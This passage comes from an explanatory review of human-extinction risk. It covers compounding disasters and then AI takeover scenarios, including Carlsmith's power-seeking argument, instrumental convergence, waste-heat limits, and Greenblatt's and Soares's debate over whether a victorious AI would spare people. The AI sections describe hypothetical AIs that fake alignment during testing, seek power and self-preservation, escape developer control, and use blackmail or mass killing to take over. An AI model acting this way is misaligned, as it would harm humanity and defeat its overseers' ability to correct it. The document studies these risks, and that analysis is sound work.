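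The 2025 review reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both think climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. It also finds it implausible that wider environmental damage would do so. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues say there is no way to verify claims that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity. They propose studying the indirect effects of climate change instead.

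Recent evidence of damage to ecosystems does not settle whether a collapse would end in extinction. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says coral reefs have passed their tipping point, beyond which the damage sustains itself, and may stop functioning within a decade. That would be a disaster for people who depend on reef fishing, but it would not affect most of the places where the last survivors of a collapse might live.

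### When one disaster removes the defence against another

A cyclone that cuts off electricity can leave people without cooling in a deadly heatwave soon afterwards. Kemp and colleagues describe a global version, in which governments spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset warming while greenhouse gases keep building up. If a war or pandemic then stops the spraying, the particles fall out of the air and the planet warms abruptly, just when farmers have lost the trade and fertiliser that might have helped them adapt. Spraying might therefore improve on the typical outcome of unchecked warming while making the worst outcome worse.

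This "termination shock" can happen only if governments start such a programme. It matters for extinction because, unlike a drought, it would affect every group of survivors at once. But some places would be cooler than others, and Kemp and colleagues don't show that farming would become impossible everywhere.

Rodriguez also describes a sequence in which a nuclear winter leaves people alive only in a small area, such as part of Australia. A single drought, epidemic or war could then threaten everyone, because the survivors would have lost their best protection against local disasters, which is living far apart. She thinks it extremely unlikely that survivors would be so concentrated, and in Xia's results for the largest nuclear war, people survive in several parts of the world. However, a combination of disasters could be worse than any that Xia's team modelled.

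An invented example shows how strongly disasters would have to compound one another to cause extinction. A war and the winter that follows kill 90% of the world's 8.2 billion people, rapid warming kills 99% of the survivors, and an epidemic kills 99.9% of those who remain. That leaves 8,200 people, still above the XPT's threshold of 5,000. Each disaster in this example kills a larger share than the one before, even though the people still alive are increasingly those who were hardest to reach. This could happen if the survivors were growing weaker or crowding together, but a model would have to show how.

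### What would count as evidence?

To show that interacting shocks could reach the last survivors, researchers would need to find something that links even isolated groups, such as a change in climate, a lasting disease in wild animals or reliance on the same dwindling supplies. They would then need to show that it could kill people in the places with the best conditions.

History so far gives little reason to think that the collapse of civilisation would end in extinction. Many societies have collapsed and never recovered, but people elsewhere survived. Natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of humanity in 1931, their deadliest year in the last century. Archaeologists could look for isolated communities that died out after several shocks and record how large they were. This would help to show how many people a group needs to survive in practice, which the genetic estimates can't do. The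 comparison would be imperfect, because past communities never depended on modern industry.

Simulations could test the argument more directly. Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting complex models, including those built to study the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and testing them against a standard set of catastrophes. A model used to study extinction would have to keep running after trade and finance had stopped. It could start with 800,000 people in hundreds of groups, subject them to different sequences of shocks, and count how often nobody survived. The results would support the systemic case if everyone died in many runs even though no single shock would have killed them all, and Rodriguez's judgement if at least a few groups almost always survived.

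The lack of such evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few people have looked for it. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate change and health. Only 189 of those papers had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict.

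## How would a powerful AI's use of resources make the Earth uninhabitable?

The resource-conversion argument, in which an AI pursuing a goal of its own leaves no habitat for people, has six premises:

1. Developers build AI that is very capable and pursues goals.
2. At least one such system has goals that conflict with what its developers and users intended.
3. More power and more resources help with almost any goal, so the system seeks both.
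4. It takes control of the world from people, alone or with other AIs.
5. Its industry then grows very large.
6. The growth destroys human habitat everywhere, as a side effect.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the argument up to premise 4 into smaller steps. He asks whether, by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans, and whether developers will have strong incentives to do so. He then asks whether safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, whether some unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, and whether this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The last step is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the conditional probabilities of these steps to get about 5% in 2021, and raised his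 estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Rohin Shah went through the same steps in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he then adjusted to about 4%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called 5% "much too low". None of these is a probability of extinction, because Carlsmith's argument ends with disempowerment. Premises 5 and 6 have to get from disempowerment to extinction.

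Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend the strongest form of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything that matters. They mean the title literally, provided that developers use anything close to current techniques, a condition *Book review* spells out. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* makes much the same case. In it, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

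### Capable systems with the wrong goals

The case for premise 1 rests partly on the limits of the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals far more slowly than a computer. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that machines without those limits could learn and plan much better than people. He focuses on systems that plan using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power.

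MIRI argues that powerful AI systems will pursue goals persistently, because long projects in an unpredictable world can't be finished any other way. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but keeps playing to win and changes its plan whenever a move gets in the way. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that behave like this, because they want AI that can continue long projects despite unexpected obstacles.

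Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that powerful AI systems need to pursue goals so far that they use up the resources people depend on. She describes a range of systems, from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 °F. A system between these might use forecasts and plans to run a supermarket chain profitably, but never consider manipulating the whole population, because nobody trained it to do that. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from software.

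This is a good reason to expect many mild systems, but it is less reassuring about the most ambitious ones, because the argument requires only some AIs to be dangerous. Grace herself expects companies to build somewhat more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because other people would bear part of the harm.

On premise 2, MIRI points out that engineers don't write a modern AI's goals into it. They train the system until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped being helpful once they invented junk food. Testing might not reveal such a mismatch in an AI, because a capable system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it could get away with behaving badly.

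Grace replies that an AI's goals may not have to match human goals exactly, since people's goals already differ and that isn't considered an extinction risk. She also notes that AI learns some complicated things very well from examples. Image generators trained on photographs almost never draw a face without a nose. If AI learned human values as accurately as it learns faces, the remaining errors might be tolerable.

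An important limit of the comparison with faces is that a system can learn what people value, well enough to pass an ethics exam, without being motivated by it. Grace accepts that if training accidentally produced a system that only pretended to share its developers' goals, its real goals could be almost anything. The largest disagreement about premise 2 is probably over how often training would produce such a system.

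### Why different goals lead to the same means

Premise 3 is known as instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with something else, as people want money. The idea is that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental ones. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014. Carlsmith gives Bostrom's list:

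- staying in existence, since an agent that has been switched off can't pursue its goal;
- keeping its present goal, since a changed agent would pursue something else;
- improving its own thinking;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Carlsmith argues that power gives an agent more options, which makes it more likely to have a good one. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The researchers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks in place as barricades, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get past them. The hiders then learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could reach them. Nobody had rewarded either team for controlling objects. However, the researchers had built a world where objects were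 useful, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it would operate elsewhere.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of real systems. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and has a flaw in its goals that makes it send electricity to only one of two towns during storms. This could do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity unless the AI also started breaking into other computers or resisting repair. Training might produce AIs with flawed goals that never consider seeking power in such ways. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance" because the AI would have to understand how power could help it but consistently ignore that. Mathematicians have tried to prove versions of the claim in simplified settings. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes how much those proofs establish.

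An AI's goals may also be limited. Grace points out that a chess player who cares mostly about winning her current timed game shouldn't spend that time raising money for better equipment. Drastic changes to the world are worthwhile only for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. An AI that wanted only to answer today's emails would have little use for more resources.

Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device tests this objection. In the 2014 version, which GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises, the machine's task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Although the task looks bounded, because the hypothesis is either true or false, a machine aiming for the greatest possible certainty could always use another computer to check its work. A bounded task is therefore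 safe only if the AI stops when it is certain enough and takes account of effort, time or side effects. Developers may well be able to build such systems, but they would have to do so for every AI powerful enough to take over, including those meant to run a company for decades.

### Could it take control?

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people do, fitting about 200 years of thought into each week. MIRI concedes that technology wouldn't advance at the same rate, because experiments take time, but expects such a nation to run fewer tests and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which it could test quickly. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than people would be dangerous if they could copy themselves until they rivalled humanity in numbers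 and resources.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards and his colleagues say they think this overlooks how much AI depends on people, who mine the metals, build the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables. An AI that killed those people would soon stop working, so a superintelligent one would presumably want to keep them alive. They expect AI and people to become partners, like species that help each other. An AI could do without people only if somebody first automated the whole supply chain, and they think each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

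This objection is strong against a sudden takeover by an AI that lives only in data centres, but much weaker against a takeover after automation. An AI that still needs people has a reason to wait. MIRI compares humans to horses, which people kept in large numbers until cars did the work better. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe are real, but they protect people only if someone notices the danger and is willing to give up the profit from the next factory. An AI could also persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues answer that society should train people and develop software to resist manipulation, as it does for phishing emails. These defences may not be enough against a system much cleverer than the people it targets.

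Another objection, which Cold Takes also raises, is that several AIs might keep each other in check. If many companies and governments had powerful AI, no single system could easily defeat the rest. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on one AI defeating the others, because he asks whether power-seeking would disempower humanity "in aggregate". A balance of power protects those who have power, so it could protect people if some of the AIs reliably worked for them. If none did, the AIs might fight or bargain over the Earth's resources with nobody representing humanity.

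### From industry to heat

Once an AI had uncontested control, its industry might grow much faster than human industry does. *The industrial explosion* reports that the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. It tentatively estimates that with plenty of AI to direct them, robots that build more robots using today's physical technology might double their number in about a year.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* lists several ways continued growth could make the Earth uninhabitable. The AI might capture all of the sun's light, cover the land with data centres and factories, chill its surroundings to make computing more efficient, or take the planet apart for raw materials. Waste heat is the easiest danger to quantify. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

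*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts human energy use in 2022 at about 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. It also estimates that the Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 TW. Human energy use is therefore less than a five-thousandth of this absorbed sunlight, and today it warms the planet far less than greenhouse gases do.

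A warmer object radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. If technology adds heat, the planet warms until the outgoing radiation balances the total:

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

The table, which is a calculation and not a forecast, applies this to the Earth's effective temperature, the temperature at which a simple object would radiate as much energy as the Earth does. That temperature is about −18 °C, or 255 degrees above absolute zero.

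| Doublings of today's energy use | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4% | 2.6 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 10 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 TW | 67% | 35 °C |
| 12.6 | 122,000 TW | 100% | 48 °C |

After six doublings, energy use would be 64 times as large, but the planet would have warmed by less than 1 °C. Almost all of the damage would come in the last few doublings, so people might notice little warming until the industry was already enormous.

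If the atmosphere kept trapping the same share of heat, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to about 70 °C once waste heat matched the heat absorbed from sunlight. That might not kill everyone straight away, because the same formula would warm the South Pole only from about −49 °C to about −7 °C. By the fourteenth doubling, the South Pole would average 37 °C. Extinction would probably come sooner than this formula implies, because a hotter ocean would put more water vapour into the air, which would trap more heat.

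How long this takes depends on how fast energy use grows. If it grew by 1% a year, it would equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 880 years, which fits Balbi and Lingam's finding that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. If it doubled every six years, it would reach that level in about 75 years, and if it doubled every year, in less than 13. MIRI writes that the Earth could become uninhabitable "within a few months", from waste products as well as heat. For heat alone to do this, energy use would have to double every week or two. Growth that fast would need technology far beyond the self-replicating robots in *The industrial explosion*. An AI that started with a hundredth of humanity's energy supply would also need nearly seven more doublings.

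The calculation assumes that the added energy doesn't come from sunlight the Earth already absorbs. Coal, oil and gas would run out much too soon to supply power on this scale. The AI would have to use nuclear energy, probably from fusion, or collect sunlight in space and send the power down to Earth. Nobody has yet done either on anything like that scale.

Solar panels on the ground would heat the planet much less. They add heat only by absorbing light that the land, sea or clouds would have reflected. If the Earth absorbed all the sunlight that reached it, its effective temperature would rise by about 24 °C, and panels beneath the clouds would cause less warming than that. But an AI that covered the fields with panels would take the light that crops need, so people could starve even if the planet warmed only moderately.

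Waste heat limits machines as well as people. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes work by Nachtrieb and Smith, who call the need to radiate this heat into space the "Kelvin Limit" on the growth of AI data centres. The blog quotes a projection that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. That would only double the world's electricity use, a small step towards the numbers in the table. An AI approaching the limit would have reason to make its machines more efficient or to move its industry into space. Better efficiency would only delay the problem, because even if just a tenth of the energy used turned into heat, just over three more doublings of energy use would produce the same amount of heat.

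The limit would protect people only if it stopped the machines first, and crops fail at temperatures that many machines can tolerate. A more serious objection is that the AI could move into space, since with the rest of the solar system available it might leave the Earth alone. Whether it would have any reason to do so is part of the question of whether it would spare people at all. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". Premise 6 requires that tendency to extend to every habitable place, which is more than most arguments for AI takeover are meant to show.

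### How a goal changes the layered model

In the layered model, a disaster has to get past prevention, response and resilience to cause extinction. A nuclear war or a flood that gets past one layer is often not much more likely to get past the next, but a capable AI could use the same abilities to defeat all three. An AI that could hide its goals from its developers might also be able to outmanoeuvre governments and then find ways to use the land where survivors were living.

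An invented example shows how multiplying average probabilities can understate the risk of extinction. Suppose that 90% of the misaligned AIs that escape control are weak, with a 1% chance of taking over and a 1% chance of leaving no survivors if they do. The other 10% are strong, and both chances are 90%. The average for each step is 9.9%, and multiplying the averages gives about a 1% chance that an escape ends in extinction. The correct chance is 8.1%, because strong AIs carry out nearly all of the takeovers. After a takeover, the chance that nobody survives is 82%.

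The danger from an AI pursuing a goal also doesn't have to fade over time. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to stop people from containing it. Stored food could keep a group alive through a nuclear winter, but it would only postpone their deaths if their surroundings grew hotter each year or if machines needed the land they were living on.

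Survivors would therefore have no recovery period. Rodriguez expected scattered groups to find each other using fires and radios, but these would also reveal their locations to the AI, and rebuilding would make them look like a threat. Spreading out would also help less, because the whole planet would be overheated. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, resource conversion combines an agency risk with a habitat risk.

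All this depends on the AI continuing to function and expand. If its factories broke down after it had killed most people, or if several AIs destroyed one another's industry, the survivors would face something more like the aftermath of a war and would again have time to recover. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* also acknowledges that people might stop an AI partway through a takeover. The layers are harder to treat separately for AI than for other threats, but an AI that gets past one won't necessarily get past them all.

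### A slower route, without a takeover

People might also lose control of the Earth's resources without any AI seizing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary competition could produce an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in AI capability or an openly hostile AI. Governments, companies and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could fill most of those roles more cheaply, these institutions would need people less.

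The process might start when companies replace workers with AI because their rivals have done so. Wages fall, and more of the economy's income goes to AI-run firms that trade largely with one another. Governments come to depend on taxing those firms, so they have less to lose by ignoring voters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar sequence as a flowchart, which ends with people out of work and unable to afford what they need to survive.

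People would lose resources by being outbid for them, rather than by force as in the takeover scenario. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a piece of land grows food for ten families, who can together pay $10,000 a year for it. If an AI-run firm could earn $50,000 a year by putting solar panels on the land, it could outbid them. The same could happen with water, electricity and fertiliser. No firm would need a goal involving people, and a firm that left cheap land to farmers out of kindness might be outcompeted by one that didn't.

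The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls risks like this "accumulative", in contrast to "decisive" risks, in which a single event settles the outcome. In her account, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock that it would once have absorbed causes a collapse. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe latent risk similarly, but neither they nor Kasirzadeh explain what would kill the last survivors. If the collapse also stopped the AI-run economy, it would end the pressure on the survivors' land.

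*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because millions of people who could no longer afford food would probably strike, vote for restrictions or attack data centres long before they starved, and the unrest might slow the technology down. The assumption is more plausible if people lose power slowly, or if governments pay them enough to live on while their influence declines.

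Property could protect people too. Landowners could refuse to sell their farmland, and shareholders in the AI-run firms would grow richer as the firms grew. A few thousand families who kept their farms would be enough to prevent extinction. Everyone would die only if courts and governments stopped protecting those families, or if the growth around them ruined their land. The gradual route therefore gives a stronger reason to expect disempowerment than extinction.

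Waste heat is one way growth could ruin land that nobody had bought. As with carbon dioxide emissions, each firm gains from its own energy use while everyone shares the warming. A single AI in control of the world could cap its energy use if it had a reason to. Many competing firms and states would need an enforceable agreement, which people with little remaining influence would struggle to secure. The AIs might agree on a cap to protect their own machines, but it could still allow temperatures well above those at which crops fail.

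## Would an AI that had taken power let people live?

An AI with uncontested control of the Earth could make it uninhabitable, but it could also choose to leave people somewhere to live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies. Averaged over all the outcomes he considers, about 50% of the people alive at the time die. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gives a separate guess for each step, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the total changes.

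Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, other than by paying people for it in deals that the AIs mostly keep. He counts the result as extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI alters them beyond recognition against their will, but not if they agree to have their brains scanned and run on a computer, which he calls uploading. If everyone agreed to uploading and no living bodies were left, humans would be extinct biologically but not by his definition.

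### Three causes of death

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill people in three ways:

- Killing people could help the AIs win, or help them keep power afterwards. Failed attempts along the way might also kill many.
- The AIs' industry could grow until it left people nowhere to live.
- The AIs could want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in the material AI learns from, so training might leave an AI with strange wishes about them.

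| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate guess | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. But the 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. If the three causes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses.

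He estimates that about 35% of people die on average in the other 75% of cases. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%. The 35% fits his other guesses, which imply that when some people survive, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself about 21%.

The figures for industrial expansion matter most, and they depend on a guess about the AIs' motives. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough. Multiplying these gives 68%. He raises this to about 75% to account for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25% of cases a large share of people die, and in 15% everyone does.

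In the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised his estimates to perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills most people and perhaps a 25% chance of something like extinction. If his other guesses stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third.

### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks a small motive could be enough for an AI to spare people, because it would give up so little by doing so. An AI that controlled the Earth might go on to settle other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies keep moving out of reach, so any delay would leave the AI with fewer of them. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

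The AI could build industry at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause briefly while it moved people into them, and then resume growing, so people might survive even if the oceans boiled. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than building shelters, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

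Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave a similar range in 2023, from a billionth to a trillionth. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that protecting the environment, and even honouring gods whose existence they doubt. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and finds it hard to be confident that it wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that built it.

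When sparing people would take so little, even a faint preference could decide whether they live, including a faint preference for killing them. Slight concern for people would also do little to prevent the other two causes of death. If killing a billion people made a takeover much more likely to succeed, an AI would have to care about them a great deal to give up that advantage.

### The case that everyone dies

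Nate Soares of MIRI made the opposing case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), where he gives several reasons to expect that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them.

The first is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning the life on a square metre of the Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight there. The AI could use this energy to think or build slightly faster, and so reach more galaxies before they were out of range. The Sun has vastly more energy, but the AI could take both. Taking the Sun's energy by surrounding it with solar collectors would also kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze.

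People could also be a threat to the AI because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another that could compete with it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every person would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

He also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful, because an AI that could rearrange matter well enough could turn a person's atoms into a better worker or trading partner. Horses survived the arrival of the car only because some people like having them around, and he thinks an AI would need a similar fondness for humans to keep them alive.

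Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AI were indifferent, but they disagree about how likely indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over, so the AIs that do take over are mostly those where the attempt failed. The commenter puts the chance that such an AI has a small motive to let people live at no more than 10% to 15%, while Greenblatt puts it at 85%. With everything else in the first step unchanged, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to between 8% and 12%.

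Greenblatt replies that AIs could develop some concern for people without any serious effort beyond what companies need to sell their products, because humans often give some weight to what other creatures want. Another commenter objects that this generalises from a single example, since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has studied. The commenter adds that if Greenblatt is right, it should be fairly easy to strengthen that concern until an AI is safe.

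An AI that cared slightly about humans might also care in a way that doesn't save anyone. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation of them. He and Yudkowsky give other examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to change them. An AI that gave "people" what they wanted might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might also grant every human wish, and so kill everyone the first time someone wished for that.

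These examples make a stronger case that the future would be bad than that humans would go extinct. In several of them people survive, for instance in a world frozen at the values of the 2020s or one where an AI slowly steers how they develop. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the examples as illustrations, not predictions, but the step from "caring in the wrong way" to "nobody survives" requires many more of the possibilities to end in death.

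### Apples and peaches

An AI that cared about people in the right way might still not act on it. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter argued that Greenblatt had confused having a slight preference for something with spending a small share of resources on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

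Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare people. If each galaxy is worth the same to the AI, however many it already has, it will spare people only if it values them more than whatever else it could get from that galaxy. This is true even though the galaxy is only a billionth of the total.

The answer changes if the AI has diminishing returns, so that each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies:

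loss from giving up one galaxy = ln(1,000,000,000) − ln(999,999,999) ≈ 0.000000001

On the same scale, doubling the number of galaxies the AI has is worth about 0.7, so it would spare people even if their survival mattered to it only a millionth as much as that. A taste for variety could also lead the AI to spare people, just as a shopper who tires of peaches sometimes buys an apple. But if the AI likes many other things more than people, it may never choose to keep them, just as the shopper may never buy apples if they are only the tenth favourite fruit.

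Greenblatt replied that he assumes neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. He uses "slight concern" to mean that the AI would give up a billionth of its resources, even after learning how rich it was. He thinks that even people who try to do the most good overall would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for another galaxy, because they care about how they treat those who already exist as well as what the universe ends up containing. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people.

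Greenblatt therefore did not make the mistake, but his 85% is now harder to defend. He has defined slight concern as the kind that leads an AI to spare people even at some loss to itself, so the 85% must include the chance that an AI has that kind. The commenter doubted that a typical AI trained by trial and error to earn rewards would have it. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would care enough for its own reasons, without any deal.

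The same commenter suggested that a weak preference for preserving the Earth could also have less effect in a plan with many steps. Suppose an AI would choose to preserve the Earth 10% of the time in a single quick decision. If the Earth survived only when the AI made that choice at five separate steps, with the same odds each time, it would survive once in 100,000 tries. This assumes that the AI decides afresh at each step, which a system that sticks to its plans wouldn't do.

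In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky uses an analogy with money to argue that an AI wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because it is a small share of the total. The Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. He couldn't give that much to each of the world's 8.2 billion people, because it would cost more than $600 billion. An AI might likewise have too many small concerns to devote resources to them all.

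Most people see a large difference between refusing a gift and killing someone for money. Few rich people would kill a stranger to save $77, though many would ignore a letter asking for it. Blocking the Earth's sunlight would be closer to killing, and Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI seeing that difference.

### Bargains, allies and rivals

Greenblatt thinks an AI might keep people alive out of kindness, or because someone else would reward it for doing so. For example, if it later met aliens who cared about humans, it could trade with them. He also considers acausal trade, in which two agents that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. When a commenter asked how much of the hope came from each reason, he said maybe 60% from trade and 40% from kindness, but that he didn't know.

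This part of the argument is hard to assess because nobody knows whether such trading partners exist or what they would want. They might pay for frozen copies of people, or for people kept in a pleasant zoo. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he would still say those people had died. Greenblatt replies that the highest bidder probably wouldn't want an outcome that people consider as bad as death.

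An AI that still depended on human allies during a takeover might avoid killing people so as not to lose their help. Greenblatt also points out that coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Commenters replied that coup leaders need people to govern and foreigners to trade with, while an AI might need neither. Their reply is weaker for the period before robots can do all the work, when an AI would still need people. Mass killing could also provoke a strong response. For both reasons, a patient AI might do better to gain power slowly.

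An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them because it was impatient. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4% of the total value from a month's delay, four million times as much as a billionth of it. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also be less interested in a long struggle for power and more willing to make deals with people. The AI might also neglect to spare humans, as people often neglect things that take little effort but matter very little to them.

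Competition between AIs seems more worrying. AIs would lose almost nothing if they all delayed their expansion by a few days, but a single AI that paused while its rivals kept going could lose most of its share. To avoid that, it might take land or energy that people needed, even if it would have preferred to spare them. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An agreement between the AIs could prevent it if they trusted one another and at least one of them wanted people included.

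Weaker AIs might be more dangerous to people than stronger ones. A very powerful AI could ignore people, while one only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to sabotage or a rival AI built to stop it. Having many rogue AIs also makes it more likely that at least one would gain from mass killing. But killing 90% of people may not help an AI much more than killing 30%, and killing the last few scattered survivors may not help it at all.

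### What today's AI systems can show

Today's language models often behave considerately towards people, which is slight evidence against the idea that an AI will be indifferent to them by default. But developers train the models to behave that way, and none has been powerful enough to do without people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that kind behaviour now is fairly weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do when it had far more options. One commenter thought that language models do seem to have some kindness, but still gave an even chance that a future AI would end up pursuing only its strongest motive.

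Greenblatt's argument needs evidence that a system keeps giving up the same share of its resources for people as the amount at stake grows. Researchers could test this in simulated economies, using long plans as well as quick decisions. A failure would weaken his case, but a system might pass only because it had learned what its developers wanted to see.

One respondent in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll from December 2025, noted that companies usually shut models down after a fairly short time. A model that wanted power might therefore try to seize it early, by violence or blackmail, even if it would probably fail. An AI that had copied itself out of the company's control could wait. The short working life of models does not show that any model has goals it would fight for. Present systems also give no evidence about whether aliens would offer something in exchange for human survival.

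### Separate probabilities for takeover and extinction

If Greenblatt is even roughly right, the chance of a takeover is not the chance of extinction:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

If the chance of takeover were 20%, a figure chosen for illustration, his original 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would give a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance that people survive without power. If extinction were 95% likely after a takeover, those figures would be 19% and 1%. Two people who agree on the chance of takeover could therefore differ almost fourfold on the chance of extinction.

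Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, drew a similar distinction, but from past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. In this rough exercise, AI's expected share of control was much larger than the chance of extinction.

People often blur takeover and extinction when they quote a "P(doom)". A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that the term could mean takeover, extinction, or extinction caused by takeover. In the December 2025 poll, about 80% of the 21 people who answered didn't count disempowerment as doom. Christiano avoided the ambiguity in September 2026, when he warned of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and added that "most people could die", which allows for survivors (quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

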